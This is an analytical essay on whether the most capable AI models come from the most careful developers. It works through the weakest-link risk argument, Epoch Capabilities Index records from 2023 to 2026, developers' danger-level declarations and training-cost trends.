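# Whether the most capable AI is built by the more careful developers

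## The weakest-link argument and the objection that careful developers get there first

Frontier AI is the most capable AI any developer has built at a given date. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by other companies in the United States, China and Europe. Their models write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some of these skills could also cause mass harm. A model has a dangerous capability if it could give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own or escape human control.

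The danger depends partly on how many companies, and which ones, can build a dangerously capable model. If many can, the least careful of them may determine how much risk everyone faces. The objection is that the least careful developer rarely matters, because careful developers with large resources reach dangerous capability first.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and it accounts for much of the cost. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which protections. According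 to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation group METR, these frameworks commit developers to test for dangerous capabilities and secure the parameters against theft, and they set conditions for halting work if the protections fall short.

### Several developers, several chances

Suppose that over some fixed period the first developer's AI has a probability p₁ of causing a disaster, the second developer's a probability p₂, and so on. The chance that the first causes none is 1 − p₁. If the developers' failures are independent of one another, the chance that nobody causes a disaster is the product of all these terms, and the risk to the world is what remains:

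total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In an invented case, one careful leader carries a 1% risk and three laggards carry 10% each. The total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9³, or about 28%. If the leader became perfectly safe, the total would drop only to 27%, because almost all of the risk comes from companies whose conduct the leader does not control.

The failures are probably not independent, because developers copy what has worked elsewhere, and one flawed training method could cause several companies' models to fail at once. If the four failures overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one would equal the largest single figure, 10%. If no two ever happened together, it would be the sum of all four, 31%. Anywhere in that range, the chance is at least ten times the leader's own risk, so the worry does not depend on independence.

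### What economists mean by a weakest link

The term "weakest-link" comes from the theory of public goods, benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest individual contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when a single prize matters to everyone and any one person's effort might win it. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everybody receives.

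The probability formula differs slightly from this rule because it includes every developer's risk. Under the formula, three careless companies are worse than one, whereas under a strict minimum the second and third would make no difference. The two give the same result when all the failures coincide, and nearly the same result when one developer is far more dangerous than the others combined.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies each of Hirshleifer's categories to AI. Joint safety standards need contributions from many parties. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, would be a best shot because one team's success could serve everyone. Day-to-day safety looks more like a weakest link because unsafe development in one place could create risks everywhere, much as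 a disease outbreak in one country can spread to others. A careful leading developer may therefore discover a technique that would protect the whole world but be unable to make a rival use it.

Hirshleifer's main result is that people underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more severely under the best-shot rule. The intuition is that whoever holds the weakest link cannot rely on anyone else, and gets the full benefit of any repair they make to it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments in which participants contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions about free riding.

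A weakest-link structure does not by itself make anyone careless. The worry about AI also depends on some developers judging the danger differently or gaining a great deal by moving fast. A company that thinks its own risk is near zero sees nothing it needs to fix.

Anthropic, a leading developer, now uses this reasoning to explain its own safety rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from the point that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations if others don't. The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest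 protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is sound but limited, and it also suits Anthropic's interest in not pausing.

### The objection and its five premises

In its strongest form, the objection starts from the claim that only a few companies can gather the money, chips and skilled staff needed to train the most capable models. Those companies have a great deal to lose from a disaster, and they can afford to test their models properly. They reach each dangerous capability first, so they have time to study it and build defences. By the time a less well-funded and more reckless company reaches the same point, the leaders have moved well beyond it. The newcomer's model is then weak by the standards of the day, and the world has already prepared for what it can do. The model may even be fairly safe,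 if the newcomer copied the leaders' methods as well as their results.

That story contains five premises, and each could fail while the others held:

1. Few developers can reach dangerous capability.
2. The developers in front are more careful than the rest.
3. They are careful enough.
4. Care does not cost them the lead.
5. What later arrivals do adds little risk.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the best argument about which developers reach a capability first. In its model, a system's performance depends on how much its developer invests in training compute, and better chips and algorithms increase the performance each dollar buys every year. An access effect makes any given level of performance cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017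 and $5 in 2021. A performance effect gives every developer a better model for the same money. Smaller developers therefore reach levels of performance that big spenders reached earlier, while the big spenders reach new ones.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large compute investors will most likely encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that these capabilities will then spread and raise the chance of accidents and misuse. This supports the objection about who gets there first, but it also undercuts any hope that others won't follow. The argument is about spending, and their model gives no reason to expect large investors to be careful. Pilz and colleagues urge these investors to evaluate their models and release them responsibly, which would hardly be necessary if wealth guaranteed such care.

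Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why an organisation worried about AI should build it. It argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety research needs an institution that both has such models and puts safety first. This is a case for careful developers trying to be at the frontier, not a prediction that they will get there first. The essay also warns that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier. The worry about too much caution makes sense only if care can make a developer fall behind, and the objection requires that it can't.

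### Three readings of "first"

People who find the objection persuasive may have different claims in mind when they say that capability concentrates among the careful.

The boldest claim is that only careful developers ever reach dangerous capability. If so, the formula includes no careless companies and there are no later arrivals, so the fifth premise becomes unnecessary. But the claim requires a very strong version of the first premise, in which the barrier to entry holds permanently. The access effect works against that every year. So does any release of open weights, since, as Pilz and colleagues note, a developer who publishes a model's parameters permanently gives up control of them. The argument also still needs the premises about care, because a reckless company could just as well be among the few that get past a high barrier.

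A more modest claim is that careful developers reach dangerous capability first and others follow. This requires the field to be small only at the start. But the order of arrival does not change the formula's result, because multiplying the same terms in any order gives the same product. Arriving first reduces the total risk only if it makes later arrivals less dangerous. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, though it also needs the second, third and fourth to ensure that the early developer is safe and stays careful under pressure.

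Another possible claim is that careful developers hold most of the capability at any time, meaning the strongest models and most of the computing power to run them. This allows for any number of small, careless developers, so the first premise is no longer needed. But careful developers must then keep their lead year after year, and their larger share must be enough to contain whatever the rest do. Such containment is plausible in computer security, where Pilz and colleagues describe how the strongest models could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They also warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. In such a field, a small share of the capability might be enough to do the harm.

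Much of the disagreement comes from people confusing these claims. Evidence that rich companies lead supports the modest one, but people can easily mistake it for support for the boldest.

### How large the discount has to be

In the invented case, the total depends heavily on the fifth premise. Suppose a laggard's arrival matters only 5% of the time, because defences or stronger models contain whatever goes wrong in the other 95%. Each laggard's 10% then falls to 0.5%, and the total falls from about 28% to about 2.5%. Anyone who accepts a reduction of that size has a good reason to worry much less about the least careful developer.

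Even then, the three laggards together contribute a 1.5% risk, compared with the leader's 1%. They outweigh the leader if their arrival matters more than about 3% of the time. The dispute is therefore about how much the leader's early arrival reduces the later risk. Showing that it helps is not enough, because the objection holds only if it removes nearly all of that risk.

The other premises matter as well. The table starts from the 2.5% case and changes one thing at a time.

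| What changes | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing: leader at 1%, three laggards at 10%, arrival matters 5% of the time | 2.5% |
| Thirty laggards reach dangerous capability instead of three | 14.8% |
| The leader is no more careful than the rest, at 10% | 11.3% |
| The leader is more careful than the rest but still carries 5% | 6.4% |
| Care costs the leader its place, and a 10% developer arrives first | 10.9% |
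| Later arrivals matter in full | 27.8% |

The figures are made up, and different ones would change the ranking. In this example, losing any single premise at least doubles the risk, and the number of laggards matters a good deal even when each is steeply discounted.

Some formal work discounts the risk from less capable developers entirely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The chance of disaster at any moment depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what that knowledge can handle, so a firm that is behind adds no risk, however it behaves. Fudenberg and Koh assume this rather than derive it, and their firms do not differ in care, so the model cannot settle whether the objection is right.

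The model does show that a follower can matter in a way the formula misses. In the model, each firm earns less as its rival becomes more capable, and a disaster ends the profits of both. When the hazard is low, neither firm holds back in equilibrium. For a middle range of hazards, both firms may keep pace with safety, or both may race at full speed even though keeping pace together would pay each of them at least as well. A rival that adds no risk of its own can therefore still raise the total risk by giving the leader a reason not to slow down.

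## Who has held the frontier since 2020

The objection is a claim about which developers reach each new level of capability first, so it depends partly on which ones have done so in the past. For the years before 2023, the evidence is what developers published about their own models. Since then, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has scored most of the important models on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scores show who led the public frontier (the best model anyone had released) and by how much.

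### How the index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because every good model may pass a test that every model failed two years earlier. Scores at either extreme don't distinguish strong models from weaker ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index therefore combines 41 benchmarks and compares their difficulty using models tested on more than one.

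The method comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Item response theory gives every exam a difficulty and every student an ability, and estimates both from the pattern of marks. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

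expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around the point where C equals D and the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steep slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should solve about 25% of it and a model at 150 about 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%. A steep benchmark sharply separates models whose capability is near its difficulty, but it barely separates models that are all far above or all far below it.

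Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores, so a model gets no credit for its maker's name or its training budget. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of a range of plausible values and an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, if the statistical model is right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 to set the scale.

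The points have no natural unit, but their size can be judged by comparison. Epoch AI found that after September 2024 the frontier rose by about 14 points a year, so one point is a little under four weeks of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can usually complete.

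Measuring capability with a single number makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is mostly true. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, and it falls only to 0.68 when the two benchmarks test different kinds of skill.

The scores could still be misleading. According to a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, their spacing comes from modelling assumptions, and benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure, so a shared flaw in the tests could look like a real change in progress. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks. Epoch has some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

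Another problem is that scores change when Epoch AI refits the index with new data. An earlier version of the data had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. The September 2026 data has GPT-5.2 ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1, although neither model had changed.

The index may also understate the capability of Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that general capability accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The next pattern, which was only borderline significant, combined strength at long computer tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed it most were all Claude models, and the five that showed it least were all from OpenAI. An index that includes a lot of mathematics will therefore rank Claude lower than one built from office and software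 work. The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but a point or two would be enough to change some of the record below.

### Published results, 2020 to 2022

Epoch's current data starts in 2023. For the three years before that, the developers' own papers have to serve.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI sold access to it from mid-2020 and had no obvious rival for more than a year.

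The challengers of 2021 were bigger models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released one with 178 billion parameters in August. In October, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*). In December, DeepMind, then a separate laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published Gopher, with 280 billion. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that Gopher beat the best earlier results on 100 of the 124 tasks they could compare.

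Model size turned out to be a poor guide to capability. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44%, Gopher 60% and Chinchilla just under 68%. Megatron-Turing NLG was the largest of these models and was built by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which were among the richest companies in the world, but DeepMind overtook them within six months by using a better training method.

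Google's PaLM followed in April 2022 (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, *PaLM*, 2022). It had 540 billion parameters and was trained with far more compute than DeepMind's Chinchilla. It beat the best earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tasks and scored about 69% on MMLU.

On published results, OpenAI led until late 2021, and DeepMind and Google led through much of 2022. But OpenAI had the most capable publicly available models for the whole period, because DeepMind did not release Gopher or Chinchilla and Google did not release PaLM until 2023. The largest version of PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, released in May 2023, scored 114.7 on the ECI, compared with 126.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been out since March.

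### The record since GPT-4

Epoch's table of September 1, 2026 marks 23 models as having set a record when they came out. It keeps separate records for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, and for non-reasoning models. Five of the 23 led only among non-reasoning models, when OpenAI's first reasoning models already scored higher. The other 18 set overall records.

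| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
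| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
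| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

OpenAI set 13 of these records, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. This count slightly favors OpenAI, because it often beat its own record with a costlier "Pro" version of a model it had just released. Counting the days each developer held the lead avoids this problem. Between the release of GPT-4 and September 1, 2026, OpenAI led for about 81% of the time, Anthropic for 16% and Google DeepMind for 3%.

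The lead passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI took it four times, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind twice. Both of Google's leads lasted less than a month. Anthropic's first two lasted 40 and 84 days, and its third was ongoing when Epoch compiled the table.

Most of these leads were small. The typical record beat the previous one by about two points, or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. Of the 17 records set after GPT-4, only OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, the models that introduced long reasoning, had intervals that did not overlap with the previous holder's. The rest of the order is a best estimate, which matters most for the claim that nobody outside the three companies ever led. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with a score of 146.9, only 0.6 points below o3-pro, and the earlier version of Epoch's data put Grok 4 slightly above o3. It may well have been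 the best public model for the four weeks until GPT-5 came out. A year earlier, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B had come within about a point of the record.

### From September to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 2, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a day later (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an ECI score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, so Fable 5.1 probably held the record very briefly.

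Whether Astra or Fable 5.1 was ahead depended on the task. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a new record, but 164 on software engineering, against Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch had found a similar pattern in older Claude models. Results also varied between software tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found Astra ahead by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench v4.0, where models work through a computer's command line.

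Claude Fable 5.2 took the record back on November 9. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 174 and Astra at 169. Astra's score was three points higher than in September, presumably because Epoch had refitted the scale. About a week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) calls these the two models at the top of the index, and adds that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees when given the organisation's real work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different test, a set of professional tasks ranging from chip design to law, but judged it poor at software engineering.

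With the autumn included, OpenAI has at least 14 records and Anthropic has four or five. Google DeepMind still has two, and no other developer has any.

This is good evidence for one part of the objection. In nearly four years, no company outside the same group of three clearly took the lead, and all three publish safety frameworks and test their models for dangerous capabilities. A 2023 prediction that the same few companies would reach each new level of capability first would have been right.

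The record is weaker evidence that care has much to do with which developer leads. Outside raters usually judge Anthropic the most careful of the three, and it led for about a sixth of the time. The index's possible bias against Claude can explain only some of this. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 1.2 points higher, so a small correction would put Anthropic in front. But in August 2025, Anthropic's best model trailed GPT-5 by more than five points, or about five months of progress, which is a lot to attribute to the choice of benchmarks. For most of the period, each new level of capability first appeared in an OpenAI model, so the second and third premises depend on OpenAI's care at least as much as on Anthropic's.

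### Models the public has not seen

Developers have models before they release them, sometimes for many months. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and did not disclose it for a year. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research until March 2023, as it explains in *Core views on AI safety*. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent seven months testing and adjusting it before release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it to the public until April 2025.

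These delays are long compared with a typical lead of seven weeks, so a company's choice of release date can determine who appears in the table. If Epoch had dated o3 from its announcement, and the December version had been about as strong as the one OpenAI eventually released, Gemini 2.5 Pro would never have held the record. A company that spends longer on safety testing will also appear to lead less often than it does, which partly explains Anthropic's small share of the record.

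The clearest case came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. Epoch's table has no score for it. On the public record, OpenAI led in spring 2026 with GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic took the lead only in June, with Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was nearly as strong as Fable 5, Anthropic had already been ahead for two months by then.

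According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculated a capability score for Mythos Preview with its own version of Epoch's method. But Anthropic included internal benchmarks that nobody else runs, so the score isn't on Epoch's scale.

Safeguards can distort the scores of released models too. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different protections. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when an outside tester's question triggered Fable 5's safeguards, the model refused to answer, or the tester could have an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. That happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. Each tester had to decide whether to measure what the model could do or what a customer would get. Outsiders could not check the results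 against Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

For the objection, when a developer first has a model internally often matters more than when it releases the model, because the model can escape the developer's control, or a thief can steal its parameters, before any customer has used it. The public record shows only that a developer had reached a given level by a certain date, and it may have done so earlier.

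### Whether dangerous capability arrives with general capability

The ECI measures general capability, but the objection is about dangerous capability. If the two rise together, the developer that leads the index will also reach each dangerous capability first.

Epoch's post about Claude's profile describes two possible worlds. In the first, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves every skill at once. In the second, each skill takes separate work, and models look generally capable because their developers can afford to do all of it. The leader in general capability would reliably be first to develop each dangerous capability only in the first world. In the second, a developer that concentrated on biology or hacking could overtake the leader in that area. The post treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the second world.

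Epoch AI also scores models on cyber skills alone, using many tests that the general index leaves out. But its *Domain-specific ECI* warns that readers can't use these scores to judge long-term trends. The remaining evidence is the developers' own announcements that a model has reached a danger level set in their safety frameworks, or that they can no longer rule this out.

| Date | Developer and model | What the developer declared | Model's ECI | Record at the time |
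|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the level that requires ASL-3 protections | 143.0 | 147.1 (o3) |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passed the early-warning line for cyberattack | 145.8 | 147.5 (o3-pro) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as "High" for biology and chemistry | no score | 147.5 (o3-pro) |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Passed the early-warning line for weapons of mass destruction | no score | 147.5 (o3-pro) |
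| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | Treated as "High" for cyberattack | 156.2 | its own |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release because of cyber skills | no score | 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Reached "Critical" for cyberattack | 166 | its own |

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out, as it had with earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It had not established that the model could do this, but it switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of protections against theft and misuse. OpenAI's "High" level for biology describes much the same danger, and in July OpenAI also acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a novice could use ChatGPT agent to cause severe harm.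 Google DeepMind sets its early-warning thresholds below its danger levels so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches one.

Anthropic was the first of these companies to declare, although Claude Opus 4 scored four points below o3, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" level, but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Outside evidence gives little reason to think Opus 4 was the more dangerous model in biology, though it may have been. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) set models difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. It was published before Opus 4 came out and did not test it, but o3 answered 43.8% correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic more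 likely acted on a lower standard of proof, in which case the date of a declaration reflects the company's caution as much as its model's capabilities.

The same difficulty is more serious with developers who declare nothing. In July 2025 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which scored 144.8 on the ECI, above Opus 4, but it announced no danger level. Epoch's warning about open-weight models and benchmark training applies here, and the model may have been weaker in biology than its score suggests. But a developer who doesn't test for a capability will never report finding it, so the list of declarations tends to show careful developers reaching dangerous capabilities first, whether or not they do.

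Cyberattack skill matches the general frontier more closely. OpenAI's first "High" model, GPT-5.3 Codex, held the ECI record when it came out. Two months later, cyberattack skill jumped. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The general index shows no comparable jump. One reason may be that an attack works only if every step in a long series works, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

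Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this skill, and that the ability emerged from better coding, reasoning and independent work. This fits the first of Epoch's two worlds. OpenAI says it directly trained GPT-5.3 Codex to find software flaws, as a developer would have to do in the second. Both can be true of cyber skills, which are so close to ordinary programming that any company trying to sell a good coding assistant will get some of them anyway. Biology skills are further from what most customers pay for, so they could be less closely linked to general capability.

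April 2026 also provides one of the few cases where the same outsider tested two leading companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which no earlier model had completed. Both completed it in some attempts. By that measure, the companies reached nearly the same level of capability at nearly the same time, but Anthropic restricted access to its model, while OpenAI sold its model to the general public with safeguards.

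According to 李, OpenAI announced in September that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyberattack, the top level in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. Because that is the maximum score, the test can't measure how far Astra's ability extends beyond it or rank Astra against later models that also score 100%.

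## Whether computing costs keep frontier AI to a few firms

No company outside the same three has clearly led the public frontier since GPT-4 came out, and the obvious explanation is that others can't afford the training compute. If cost does keep them out, the objection's first premise, that few developers can reach dangerous capability, is well supported. But leading the field costs far more than reaching the level the leaders had a year ago.

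### What people expected in 2023 and 2024

In June 2023, a former head of Google India asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether an Indian start-up could build a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. According to DailyAI, Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". He added that it was the founders' job to try anyway.

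The best figures behind this view come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated the cost of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive to train when it was released. The estimates cover the energy used and the value the hardware lost during training. By this measure, costs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at $40 million. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and only a handful of large companies and government institutions could afford one.

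The $40 million understates what a newcomer would have needed. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times as much. The lower figure counts only part of that price because the same chips could go on to train other models. Developers also run experiments and abandon failed attempts before the final run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that development as a whole, including the final run, takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. For the four models they studied most closely, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of development.

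### How better algorithms help followers and leaders

The forecast tracked the largest run of each year. The cost of matching an older model moves in the opposite direction, for reasons that Pilz and colleagues set out in two steps. Hardware determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. If i is the investment and p is the performance, then

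p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ turns dollars into operations and fₐ turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time.

In the studies Pilz and colleagues cite, the number of operations AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given score every nine months. At these rates, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $28 million next year and $8 million the year after.

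Leaders can pull further ahead through the performance effect. A leader that spends $100 million again next year gets what would have cost about $360 million at this year's efficiency. If it also raises its spending 2.4 times, in line with the cost trend, the figure rises to about $850 million.

Language models may not improve at the same rate as image classifiers, but in one early case the rate was close. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

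Pilz and colleagues also expected the leaders' advantage to widen because large companies were raising their investment faster than anyone else and had begun to keep their algorithms secret. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but it published almost none of this for GPT-4. If secrecy worked, followers would get the cheaper chips without the better algorithms, and the access effect would be much weaker.

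### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it matched or beat leading closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By then, OpenAI's o1 was well ahead of all three. DeepSeek-V3's low cost attracted more attention than its performance.

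*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training the model at just under $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), an extra stage for handling long documents, and the final adjustments. It excludes earlier research and test runs, the purchase price of the chips, and the salaries of the more than a hundred researchers and engineers listed in the report.

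The omissions matter, but they don't make DeepSeek-V3 an expensive model. If DeepSeek's experiments were in the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed for other developers, all the compute behind the model would have cost between $7 million and $22 million. On a similar basis, the hardware cost of developing GPT-4, a much weaker model, was about $90 million. But DeepSeek had a large expert staff, a cluster of about 2,000 advanced chips and a rich backer, unlike the kind of company Altman had been asked about.

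Storyboard18 reports that in India in February 2025, Altman said people had taken his 2023 remark out of context, but he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pretrained models. This claim is narrower than the original, and the later evidence fits it better.

### Similar scores from very different amounts of compute

Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates alongside its capability scores. The figures below come from its spring 2026 data, so some scores differ slightly from the September ones.

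| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

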